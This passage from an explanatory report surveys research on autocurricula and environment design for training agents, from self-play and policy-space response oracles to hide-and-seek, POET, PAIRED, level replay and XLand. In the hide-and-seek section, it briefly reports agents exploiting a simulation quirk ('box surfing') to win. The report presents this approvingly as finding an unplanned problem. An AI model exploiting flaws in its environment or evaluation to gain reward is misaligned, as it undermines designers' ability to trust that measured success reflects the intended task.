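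If they are right, groups of learners would get a graded social curriculum of the kind this report is looking for. The sequence might end early for several reasons, and Leibo and colleagues reply to three. The first is that punishing offenders may take very little effort. They accept that this is sometimes true, for instance where everyone can see who is farming which land, but say that many shared resources are hard to monitor. The second is that many people could punish together, so that nobody has to do much. They answer that organising joint punishment also takes effort, and that real communities put a good deal of work into it. The third is that people might cooperate to protect a reputation that matters in other dealings. They reply that this gives cheats a reason to inflate their reputations, which someone then has to check.

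These replies make it plausible that some burden always remains, but they do not show that each dilemma is harder than the last. If one watchman can guard a pasture that feeds a hundred families, the quarrel over his wages is a smaller problem than the one he solved, and the sequence of dilemmas could shrink to nothing. Leibo and colleagues leave open whether anyone can state the property formally and which experiments would test it.

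### Rock, paper, scissors

Self-play is the simplest way to run an exogenous autocurriculum. The agent trains against a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does and is always at about the same level. TD-Gammon, an early success, learned backgammon well enough to compete with human experts, and AlphaGo later used self-play for Go.

But the challenges may repeat. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner's best response to a player who always chooses rock is paper. The best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock, which restarts the cycle. If each new player trains only against the latest one, the cycle can continue forever. Every player beats its predecessor, so a graph of wins against the previous player would show constant success, even though the tenth player is no better than the first.

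Training against a pool of all past players breaks the cycle. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the learner faces each player in the pool equally often.

| Pool of past players | Rock scores | Paper scores | Scissors scores | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper |
| Rock, paper | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Paper |
| Rock, paper, paper | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Paper or scissors |
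| Rock, paper, paper, scissors | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | Scissors |

Whichever choice is too rare in the pool eventually becomes worth adding, and the proportions move towards one third each. Every choice scores 0 on average against a balanced pool. No opponent can exploit a player who picks at random in those proportions.

This way of choosing opponents is known as fictitious play. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more general method called policy-space response oracles. The program keeps a set of policies for each player, starting with one that acts at random. It plays the policies against each other and records the average payoffs in a table. From the table it calculates a meta-strategy, which says how often each stored policy should play. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy against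 opponents drawn in those proportions, adds the result to the set, and repeats the process. (The "oracle" is the training step, which supplies an approximate best response.)

Different meta-strategies reproduce older methods. Equal weights give fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives the endless chase described above. In the double oracle method, the program uses a Nash equilibrium of the table. If it starts with rock, it adds paper. With only rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so it adds scissors. With all three, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and no strategy beats it.

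The pool prevents cycling, but it can also end the curriculum, because a learner that has found the equal mixture has nothing left to learn about this game. Leibo and colleagues expect the same in any game with few strategies. Go and chess have so many strategies that self-play seems to keep finding new ones. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, rediscovered several opening patterns that human experts use, then dropped some of them for its own variations. So some forgetting is harmless, as long as the player can still beat opponents who use the old methods.

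Training with a varied pool also prepares an agent for co-players it hasn't trained with. Lanctot and colleagues showed this with laser tag, in which two agents move around a small map and score by hitting each other with light beams. They trained several pairs separately under identical conditions, then swapped partners between pairs. The new pairs earned 34.2% less than the original pairs on the smallest map and 71.7% less on the largest, because each agent had adapted to one particular co-player. A practical version of policy-space response oracles cut these losses to 5.5% and 15.0%. In two other games, where the agents had little need to adjust to each other, swapping partners caused almost no loss.

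### Unequal rivals and easy stalemates

Researchers knew about these problems from competitive coevolution, which breeds programs by letting them compete and copying the winners with small changes. In a 1997 paper, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed testing new players against a "hall of fame" of good players from earlier generations. The hall of fame has much the same purpose as the pool of past players.

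Cycling is one of three well-known ways in which coevolution fails. Another is that one rival becomes much stronger than the other. If the weaker side loses every game, nothing it tries changes its reward, so it can't tell which attempts were better. The stronger side wins whatever it does and has no reason to improve. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about training a novice program directly against a human grandmaster. Self-play avoids this problem when both sides do the same job, but if an attacker and a defender need different skills, one can still become much stronger than the other.

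Rivals can also settle into a mediocre stable state, where neither challenges the other much and neither finds a small change that helps. The two children who always grab the toy are in a state like this. Something would have to push them out of it before an arms race could start, and more rounds of the same game won't necessarily do that.

### Training whole populations

One way to keep rivals evenly matched is to train many agents at once and choose which ones play each other. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) did this in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, using Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the screen image and the game's points.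 The population had 30 agents, and each match took place on a newly generated map. The matchmaking program favoured teammates and opponents of similar skill, so that the result was uncertain enough for the agents to learn from it.

Unlike most training systems, this one also varied the agents' rewards. A single win or loss gives little information about which of thousands of actions mattered, so each agent had internal rewards for events that score points, such as capturing a flag. The system replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, including their internal rewards. This is a small version of the outer process that shaped human drives. But the system could only change how much each agent valued events the game already scored, and it kept whatever won matches, so a concern for teammates that didn't help the team win would have had no advantage.

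The trained agents outperformed humans. On maps that were new to both sides, pairs of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. In a separate trial, two professional games testers practised against a fixed pair of agents for twelve hours and still won only 25% of games. The agents had faster reactions and better aim at short range, but they still outperformed humans when the experimenters reduced their accuracy to a human level. They could also play alongside unfamiliar people. In the main tournament, humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning.

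The agents learned about places and flags before they learned much about each other. Jaderberg and colleagues tested what they could read from an agent's network at different points in training. They found knowledge of the agent's own base first, then of the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later of tagging and the teammate's situation. Around the middle of training, agents began following a teammate who was carrying the flag, but they later stopped.

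In Malthusian reinforcement learning, the size of the population changes too. The name refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued that a rise in income led to a rise in population. Agents belong to species, and all members of a species share one neural network. The agents live on separate simulated islands, and if a species does well on an island, more of its members appear there in later episodes. A strategy that works well for a few agents therefore leads to a larger population, in which it may stop working.

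Leibo, Perolat and colleagues tested this in a game about clams. Each agent starts as a larva in the middle of a map and can settle at any time, after which it grows a shell and filters food but can never move again. Richer feeding patches lie some distance away. An agent training alone settles at once, because every step it delays loses it reward and it never gets far enough to find a patch. A bonus for curiosity led it there only occasionally. In a crowd, however, shells that touch earn nothing, so the larvae spread out until some reach the patches. Agents trained this way still swam to a patch when the experimenters put them on an island alone. Agents trained in crowds of a fixed size also found the patches, but less consistently, and their performance later fell.

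The clam experiment clearly demonstrates exploration by exploitation, but the skill the agents learned, finding food, was physical. Other agents helped them learn it by making it unrewarding to stay in one place.

Another of their games is closer to a social problem. Two kinds of shrub suppress each other's growth, and an animal gets more reward by eating the same kind repeatedly. An animal that specialises in one kind leaves more room for the other, which benefits the animals that eat the other kind. Four species with separate networks divided the work and got more reward than a single species whose members had to fit both roles into one network. The result was similar when one kind of shrub gave far more reward than the other, even though this left some animals with the worse role. The species did not have to agree on roles, since each got better at whatever it happened to start with.

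### Agents that play hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019). Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers could not move and nobody earned a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, each hider received 1 at every step when all the hiders were out of sight, and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 for going too far outside the play area. They received no reward for touching a box or ramp.

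The agents went through as many as six strategies:

| Strategy | What the agents did | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders ran away and seekers chased them | Early in training |
| Fort building | Hiders locked boxes together or against walls and stayed inside | After about 25 million episodes |
| Ramp use | Seekers dragged a ramp to the fort and jumped in | After another 75 million |
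| Ramp defence | Hiders took the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before building | After another 10 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode it to the fort | After about 380 million in total |
| Surf defence | Hiders locked all the boxes before building | After box surfing |

The counts are approximate. Baker and colleagues also report that the default setup took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours, to reach ramp defence, where they had expected progress to stop. Box surfing was possible only because a quirk in the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was gripping. Real children could not do this, but it is a good example of learners finding a problem nobody had planned.

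The sequence depended on a lot of computing. Each training update in the default setup used 64,000 short chunks of play, and training never succeeded with 16,000 or 8,000. During training, the part of the system that estimated future rewards had access to the whole state of the game, including things the agents could not see. Without that access, agents trained with the same amount of computing did not progress beyond using ramps.

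Varied worlds also mattered. With random walls and rooms, all six strategies appeared, even with one agent on each side and a fixed number and shape of boxes. Without walls, teams of one to three agents developed four of them, and single agents developed two. Competition between the learners therefore needed a sufficiently rich physical world to produce all six strategies, and in this case a program generated that world.

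The agents cooperated within their teams. Hiders often fetched separate boxes for the same fort. When preparing to defend against box surfing, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. But teammates shared every reward, so they had no conflicts of interest to settle. The game had many exogenous challenges but lacked the endogenous ones that Leibo and colleagues associate with institutions.

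Variants of the game led to other uses of tools. When the hiders had to protect food, they pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes. In another variant, hiders could earn extra reward by eating food while hidden, but each piece they ate reappeared somewhere else. They learned to build a fort large enough to cover everywhere it might appear. When the experimenters enlarged that area, the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves, apparently settling into a stable but mediocre strategy.

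To test whether the agents had learned anything of wider use, Baker and colleagues trained them further on each of five new tasks. They compared these agents with agents starting from scratch and with agents that had earlier trained on their own with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

- **Object counting:** the agent watched boxes disappear behind walls and had to say how many had gone each way. Hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than those trained for exploration.
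- **Lock and return:** it had to find a box, lock it and go back to where it started. Hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both comparison groups.
- **Sequential lock:** it had to lock four boxes in an order it could discover only by trying. Hide-and-seek agents again did slightly better than both.
- **Construction from blueprint:** it had to put boxes on marked places. Hide-and-seek agents did slightly better here too.
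- **Shelter construction:** it had to build a shelter around a cylinder. Hide-and-seek agents reached the same final score as beginners but took slightly longer.

The shelter result is surprising, since these agents had been building forts for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily, and that most of the gains on the other tasks came from the agents' better representations of what they saw. They also tested agents from each of the six phases. Memory for places improved as the strategies advanced, and agents from the last phase did 20% better than those from the first on lock and return. At handling boxes, though, agents that had only learned to run and chase did about as well as those that had used tools.

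All five tasks involved a single agent. They measured memory, navigation and object handling, not whether the agents had learned to predict a seeker or work with a new partner. The game may not have required much of either. Children's hide-and-seek depends on the seeker not knowing where to look, but a well-locked fort works even if the seeker knows exactly who is inside. The six strategies are strong evidence that rivals can keep giving each other new strategic problems for a long time, though most of the solutions were physical. Baker and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and think the game, as it stands, is unlikely to produce strategies beyond these six.

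### What has followed

Song and Schneider (2025), in *Genetic Algorithm for Curriculum Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents in self-play can disrupt each other's training. To make competition more reliable, they use an evolutionary search to choose both the environment and the opponent. The opponent follows a fixed schedule of actions, so the learner can't win by confusing it. They report better results than several earlier methods in two-player contests. However, this opponent doesn't react to the learner within a game, so the training lacks part of what makes a situation social.

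Policy-space response oracles are now a family of methods, surveyed in *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024). Recent versions include those in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026), which is about training with less experience, and *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026). Work on two-player zero-sum games is useful for computing strong play, but interactions within a family are seldom zero-sum.

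The main restatement of the autocurriculum view is more cautious than the original about competitive games. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) argue that AI will need new data once it has absorbed what humans have already produced, and that interacting agents could supply it. They want "compounding innovation", in which each discovery creates opportunities for the next, but they think arms races alone will not produce it. As players of a two-player zero-sum game improve, the strategies worth using narrow to a few that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the players then meet little that is new.

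They expect more from lasting relationships, where it matters who the other agent is. Agents that remember one another can return favours, but they can also cheat. Detecting cheats then becomes useful, which in turn favours cheats who are harder to detect. This would be an arms race in social understanding that, unlike hide-and-seek, involves memory and individual identity. It could still stall, because when discovering something takes a lot of effort, agents may do better by copying others, and if most agents copy, there are fewer discoveries to copy.

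Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also give some support to the developmental view. They say that animals do not learn to solve social dilemmas from scratch, because hormones and inborn brain circuits help them form bonds, which make relationships easier to manage. They would let some parts of an artificial society emerge from interaction and build in other parts, such as curiosity or the ability to learn from others. This is a substantial concession, because a designer who builds in motives no longer relies on interaction to create everything the learner needs. The researchers also say that current multi-agent algorithms still fail to produce compounding innovation, and that each mechanism they discuss has had only partial success on its own.

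### The need for memory

Leibo and colleagues themselves questioned from the beginning whether autocurricula would generate enough variety to remove the need for hand-built tasks, and answered "Perhaps not." Learners may keep acquiring and losing the same skills, as in rock, paper, scissors. Other animals also compete and cooperate but have not accumulated inventions as people have, so interaction alone cannot explain that accumulation.

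Leibo and colleagues think the difference lies in our exceptionally long cultural memory. People can learn an old solution from others even when nobody currently needs it, so a group is less likely to return to a problem it has already solved. They suggest two ways this could build on itself. In the first, a growing population competes for limited resources, which encourages inventions. People copy the useful ones, the population grows further, and a larger group is less likely to lose a skill when one master craftsman dies. In the second, human groups punished violent members, often by killing them, and so gradually bred a more tolerant species. Tolerance made communication easier, which helped groups maintain shared rules and agree on whom to punish.

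A pool of past opponents partly does this by keeping old strategies in circulation, so that new players have to deal with them. But the training program maintains the pool, and the agents cannot explain a strategy or the reason for a rule to a newcomer. The last open question in their paper is how to create something like cumulative culture in a simulation.

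## The view that a teacher program should generate the worlds

The hide-and-seek agents developed all six strategies when a program varied the walls and rooms, but that program did not adjust to how well the agents were doing. Researchers in unsupervised environment design want the program to adapt to the learner's performance. They expect general skills to develop if the program has a rich enough space of tasks and keeps choosing ones at the edge of what the learner can do. Most of their work is about walking and finding a route. Applied to social skills, their view implies that a designer need only supply a space of tasks that includes social problems, and the program will choose those problems when the learner is ready for them.

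Some proponents of this view also doubt that interaction between learners is enough. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argue that the environment and eventually the rewards must change too, because agents that only ever compete at Go, or at pushing each other off a pedestal, will never write poetry or invent mathematics.

### Obstacle courses that breed

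The POET algorithm generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot in a two-dimensional world. The robot senses the ground ahead with ten rangefinders and moves its hips and knees. It earns reward for going forward, with small deductions for tilting and effort. If it falls, it loses 100 points of reward and the attempt ends. A short list of numbers, including stump height, gap width and ground roughness, describes each course.

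The algorithm keeps a set of courses, each paired with its own agent. It begins with flat ground and an untrained neural network, and then repeats three operations:

1. Each agent trains on its own course. The training method, called evolution strategies, tries 512 slightly altered versions of the agent's network and shifts the network towards those that scored best.
2. At intervals, the program makes new courses by randomly changing the numbers that describe existing ones. A course can be a parent only if its agent scores at least 200 on it. The program tests a copy of that agent on each new course and keeps the course only if the copy scores between 50 and 300. This is the minimal criterion, which removes courses that are hopeless or trivial. The program then admits the most novel of the remaining courses.
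3. The program also tests agents on each other's courses, both as they are and after one step of training there. If a visitor outscores the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

To measure novelty, the program compares a course E with the five courses most like it, including past ones. If e(E) is the list of numbers that describes E, then

N(E) = (1/5) Σ_j ‖e(E) − e(E_j)‖,

which is the average distance to those five. When the set is full, the oldest pairs make room for new ones.

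Moving agents between courses can help in unexpected ways. In one run, an agent on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch, which worked well enough there. The program copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the copy kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. The program then moved this upright walker back to the flat course. After further training, the walker scored 349, while the original agent reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

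Wang and colleagues tested whether this roundabout process was necessary by training new agents directly on difficult courses that POET had solved. A course counted as solved when an agent reached the end with a score of at least 230. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rugged ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The new agents had learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop, because standing still is penalized less than falling.

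A conventional curriculum that started on flat ground and enlarged the obstacles step by step towards the target course did better. With as much training as POET had used to reach that course, it often solved courses in the easiest of three difficulty grades but could not match POET in the other two. POET solved no courses in the hardest grade when the experimenters switched off the exchange of agents.

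The comparison favours POET somewhat, because every target was a course it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance, which would be a drawback for a designer who wants agents to learn something specific, such as sharing fairly. But the result also matters for anyone who writes a social curriculum by hand, because a sequence of tasks that looks sensible may leave out an intermediate skill that learners can pick up only on some other task.

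### Running out of obstacles

In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) report that the number of new courses the original POET created and solved levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, because its parameters could describe only a few kinds of obstacle. They replaced the parameters with a small neural network that takes a position along the course and gives the height of the ground there. The network starts simple and gains nodes and connections through random changes, so the terrain can become more and more intricate.

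This required a new way to measure novelty, since there was no longer a simple list of obstacle sizes to compare. Under the new measure, two courses count as different if the agents rank in a different order on each. For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first where there are high stumps to step over. For each course, the program scores all current and past agents, limits extreme scores, and converts the scores to ranks. On the original obstacle courses, the new measure took 82% more computation than the old one to produce the same variety. But it needs no information about what a course contains, so it could in principle be used to recognise a new social situation from a change in which agents do well.

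The researchers also made it harder for a visiting agent to take over a course, which cut the computation by about a fifth. To track progress, they counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agents trained so far and that some agent later solved. This number was still rising in the enhanced version after 60,000 iterations, or about 12 days on 750 processor cores. It rose a little more slowly in the second half, which Wang and colleagues attribute to harder courses taking longer to solve. They still expect obstacle courses to run out eventually, because there is a limit to what a two-legged robot can physically cross.

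### Rewarding the teacher for regret

POET's minimal criterion depends on knowing what scores of 50 and 300 mean for this particular robot. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed a rule that doesn't need such knowledge. It applies to any environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent's starting point in a maze. The symbol θ denotes the settings that define one level.

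Two simpler teachers were already in use. One picks levels at random, which is called domain randomisation, but randomly placed blocks rarely form a proper maze. The other, a minimax teacher, earns more when the student earns less, so it can do best by walling in the goal. Dennis and colleagues instead reward the teacher for the student's regret, the gap between the best return obtainable on a level and the return the student gets:

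Regret^θ(π) = U^θ(π*) − U^θ(π).

Here U^θ(π) is the return of the student's policy π on level θ, and π* is the best policy for that level. The table shows invented returns for four mazes in which reaching the goal sooner gives a higher return.

| Maze | Best possible return | Student's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Short detour | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Long detour | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
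| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minimax teacher would choose the walled-in goal, where the student gets least, while a teacher rewarded for regret would choose the short detour. The regret-based teacher gains nothing from the open room, where the student already does as well as possible, or from the walled-in goal, where no student could do better. The long detour is harder, but even a perfect student would earn less there, so the regret is smaller. Dennis and colleagues therefore expect the teacher to favour the easiest levels that the student still fails. They compare these levels to Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, although this teacher gives no help.

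The best policy for a level is usually unknown, so their method, called PAIRED, estimates regret with a second student. The student they want to train is the protagonist and the other is the antagonist. The teacher builds a level, each student attempts it several times, and the program calculates

Regret ≈ max U^θ(τ_A) − mean U^θ(τ_P),

where τ_A and τ_P are the attempts of the antagonist and the protagonist. The teacher and the antagonist receive this number as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. If the goal is unreachable, both students fail and the teacher gets nothing. Once the protagonist masters a level, the gap closes and the teacher has to find a harder one. In spite of their names, the two students never meet in the maze, so neither is a social problem for the other.

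PAIRED comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose training reaches a Nash equilibrium, and the teacher and the antagonist could not gain even by changing their policies together. Then the protagonist's policy satisfies

π_P ∈ argmin_π max_{θ, π′} [U^θ(π′) − U^θ(π)],

which means that no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret. The proof treats the teacher and antagonist as a single player whose gains are the protagonist's losses, and then applies a standard theorem about zero-sum games. A further result applies when every outcome is clearly a success or a failure, with a larger gap in reward between the two groups than within either. If some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible, then a policy with the smallest worst-case regret does so too.

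Dennis and colleagues point out that learning among several agents may never reach an equilibrium. Even if it does, the guarantee covers only the levels the designer's parameters can produce and the rewards the designer has set. For example, a student with no regret in any maze may not have learned to take turns at a door.

In experiments, the PAIRED teacher began with short routes and few blocks and gradually built more complicated mazes. The researchers then tested the students on mazes designed by people, including two hard ones called Labyrinth and Maze. PAIRED students succeeded in 40% of trials in Labyrinth and 18% in Maze. Students of a minimax teacher succeeded in 10% of trials in Labyrinth and none in Maze, and those trained on random levels failed every trial in both. Using regret therefore improved the results, but PAIRED students still failed most trials in these two mazes.

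### Replaying and editing levels

A teacher that builds levels is difficult to train because it must place many blocks before it gets feedback on the level's quality. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) instead uses a random generator to build the levels and a program to choose which ones the student replays.

The decision relies on the student's value function V, its estimate of the return still to come. After each step, the program compares the old estimate with the reward received plus the new estimate:

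δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

This difference is the temporal-difference error. It is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. A level's score is the average size of these surprises over the T steps of the latest attempt,

S = (1/T) Σ_t | Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k |,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. Jiang and colleagues expect large errors on levels that the student solves only some of the time, because it can't yet predict how they will go. On a hopeless level it learns to expect failure, so the errors stay small until it has acquired useful skills elsewhere.

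The program replays level i with probability

P(i) = (1 − ρ) P_S(i) + ρ P_C(i),

where

P_S(i) = (1/rank_i)^{1/β} / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^{1/β} and P_C(i) = (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j).

The level with the highest score has rank 1, and a smaller β favours high scores more strongly. The number of episodes so far is c, and C_i is the episode in which the student last played level i. The P_C term raises the chance of replaying levels the student hasn't played for a long time, since their scores may be out of date. Suppose three levels have ranks 1, 2 and 3, and the student last played them 10, 30 and 60 episodes ago. With β at 1 and ρ at 0.1, their chances of replay are about 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22.

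On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels, this method improved performance on unseen levels in 10 games. Combined with the previous best method, it raised test returns by more than 76% over standard training. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports smaller benefits with β at 0.5 and ρ at 0.3.

A later version scores new levels but trains the student only on replayed ones. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) that this version has a guarantee like PAIRED's if it reaches equilibrium. But it still depends on the random generator producing useful levels, which becomes less likely as the space of levels grows and the student improves.

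The ACCEL method edits levels that have already proved useful. In the maze experiments, it starts with empty rooms. After the student trains on a level, the program adds or removes a few blocks or moves the goal, has the student try the result, and keeps it if the estimated regret is high. Complicated mazes build up from many small changes, much as POET's courses do. Unlike POET, ACCEL trains a single student for all levels and doesn't need a hand-picked range of scores.

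In the two-legged walking task, ACCEL reached levels about as complex as POET's with less than 0.05% of the experience, using one graphics processor. In mazes designed by people, its students had a typical success rate close to 100%, compared with below 80% for students trained with level replay.

ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so a small edit to a useful level will probably produce another useful level. This is reasonable for most mazes, although a single block can seal off the goal. Social situations may change more abruptly. Whether a boy saw his sister take a toy is a small detail, but it could completely change what she should say to him.

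### What the regret estimates really measure

These methods depend on estimates, because calculating regret exactly requires the best policy for every level, and a designer who had that would hardly need to train a student. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined the two most common estimates. Positive value loss is the level score above, except that it counts only surprises in the student's favour:

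PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k, 0 ).

Maximum Monte Carlo compares the highest return the student has ever had on the level, R_max, with what it currently expects from each observation o_t:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t)).

Rutherford and colleagues tested both estimates on a simulated robot that steers round obstacles using distance readings. They collected 2,500 levels, 250 from each tenth of the range of success rates, and checked which ones scored highly. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour levels the robot could already solve. Positive value loss was somewhat better at picking out levels the robot solved only sometimes, but its scores varied so much that it also gave high priority to levels the robot had mastered. They suspect the value function is the cause, because a robot that sees little of its surroundings can't predict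 well how an attempt will end, and both estimates depend on that prediction.

They propose using learnability instead, which is p(1 − p) for a level that the student solves with probability p. Here p is the chance of a successful attempt to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. The table compares learnability with exact regret, assuming that success earns 1, failure earns 0 and every level can be solved.

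| Success rate p | Regret, 1 − p | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

Suppose a student solves one level once in twenty tries, a second level half the time, and a third nineteen times in twenty. Regret is highest for the first level, while learnability is highest for the second and equally low for the other two. The student has few successes to learn from on the first level and little left to improve on the third.

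Their training method, Sampling for Learnability, has the current student try thousands of random levels and stores those with the highest learnability. By default, half of the student's training levels come from this store and half are new random ones. The program rebuilds the store after a set number of training updates. To compare methods, they generated 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones on which each student did worst, and tested the student on those again. Sampling for Learnability did better than established methods on these worst cases in robot navigation, mazes and a grid-based version of XLand. On the standard mazes designed by people, though, most methods did about equally well.

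When the experimenters gave the robot only solvable levels and scored them by 1 − p, which is close to exact regret, it did about as well as with learnability, so the results do not show that regret is a bad goal. The score performed poorly when they allowed impossible levels, because an impossible level scores the same as a very hard one. Rutherford and colleagues also cite earlier work by Beukman and others in which even exact regret could cause training to stagnate.

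Learnability requires a clear success or failure, fixed rules without chance events, and a simulator fast enough to run thousands of extra attempts. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the reward when outcomes are not simply success or failure. But many family quarrels end with an outcome that one child thinks fair and the other doesn't, and a designer would have to decide how to score such an outcome before a program could measure the variance.

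### Walkers, mazes, cars and physics puzzles

Newer work covers a much larger space of physical tasks. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built Kinetix, in which a program generates puzzles from two-dimensional shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The agent must bring a green shape into contact with a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. After training on tens of millions of these puzzles, a single agent could solve some human-designed puzzles it had never seen. With further training, it also solved some that agents trained from scratch could not. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) still uses the same level replay formula, and also varies the length of episodes on new levels.

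These physical tasks have one thing in common with the older ones:

| Test domain | What the generator varies | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | Gaps, stumps, steps, rough ground | Cross without falling |
| Mazes | Walls, goal, starting point | Find the goal |
| Racing cars | Bends in the track | Stay on the track and drive fast |
| Kinetix | Shapes, joints, motors, thrusters | Make the right shapes touch |

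None of them has a co-player whose wishes or memories affect which action is right. They show that a program can grade physical difficulty, in some cases better than people can, but they provide no direct evidence about social difficulty.

Defenders can reply that the method does not depend on what the levels contain. Level replay needs only levels that follow common rules and that the program can identify and load again. Jiang and colleagues give the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with each order of the deck as a level. Similarly, a designer could make a playmate's patience, favourite toy and knowledge of where that toy is into free parameters. The teacher program would only have to track which playmates the student dealt with successfully some of the time, without representing any of this as social.

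This is a good reply to the objection that the method works only for physical problems, but it leaves most of the work of designing social situations to people. Reshuffling a Hanabi deck changes the cards but not how a partner gives hints or what he remembers from the last game. Someone has to build partners that differ in these ways and set rewards that depend on treating them well. In Samvelyan's MAESTRO, the teacher program chooses the opponent together with the world, and other researchers use language models to write new levels. The original POET stopped finding new courses when it reached the limits of its obstacle parameters, and a space with only three kinds of partner could run out just as fast.

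Ignoring a level's content also has a drawback. If a space contains both walls and quarrels, neither regret nor learnability favours the quarrels. A teacher that can produce equally difficult levels by lengthening a corridor may keep doing so, and the student will become very good at navigating corridors but may not learn to handle quarrels.

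## XLand: generating worlds, games and co-players at scale

A teacher program that selects levels by difficulty alone could still give an agent social problems to solve if most of its levels contained other players with goals of their own. DeepMind tried this in 2021 with XLand, which generates both worlds and games and draws co-players from a growing pool of trained agents. Stooke and colleagues trained their agent on about 700,000 games, then looked at how it treated other players in new situations.

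### What makes up a task

An XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player, and a policy for each co-player. Changing any one of them can change what the agent should do. Suppose the agent and one co-player can each earn reward by holding either a purple sphere or a yellow one. In an open room, the agent should head for the nearer sphere. If the co-player runs off with the purple one, the agent should go for the yellow. If the co-player instead attacks on sight, the agent may need to hide or strike first. (Some players carry a gadget that removes a player or object from the world for three seconds. Others have one that freezes an object in place for five.)

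Goals use four relations: being near something (within a metre), being on a floor of a certain colour, seeing and holding. The program applies these to nine objects, five floor colours and the players, which gives 212 basic statements. A goal has up to three options, and each option joins up to three statements or their negations. For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or else see an opponent who isn't holding the yellow one. The reward in state s is

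r(s) = max over options [ min over the statements φ in that option φ(s) ],

where φ(s) is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The player therefore earns 1 at any step when at least one option is completely true, and satisfying two options at once earns nothing extra.

Stooke and colleagues estimate that even a world of 9 by 9 tiles has more than 10^16 usable layouts. With about 200 basic statements and three options of three statements each, there are more than 10^18 goals, and pairing them gives more than 10^37 two-player games. But many of these games differ only in which coloured shape has to be near which other shape, so the totals are a poor measure of how many different social situations XLand contains.

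### How cooperative is a game?

To control the mix of games, the program needs a number for how far the players' interests coincide. It lists every combination of true and false for the statements in the players' goals, then calculates

coop(G) = (combinations that reward all players) / (combinations that reward at least one player).

Competitiveness is 1 minus this number.

| Game | Possible combinations | Reward at least one player | Reward both players | Cooperativeness |
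|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both want the yellow pyramid near the yellow sphere | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One wants to hold the yellow sphere, the other to stand near the yellow pyramid | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |

In hide-and-seek, the seeker earns the reward when it can see the hider, and the hider earns it otherwise. They never earn it together, so cooperativeness is 0. When both players are rewarded for the pyramid being near the sphere, they always earn the reward together, so cooperativeness is 1.

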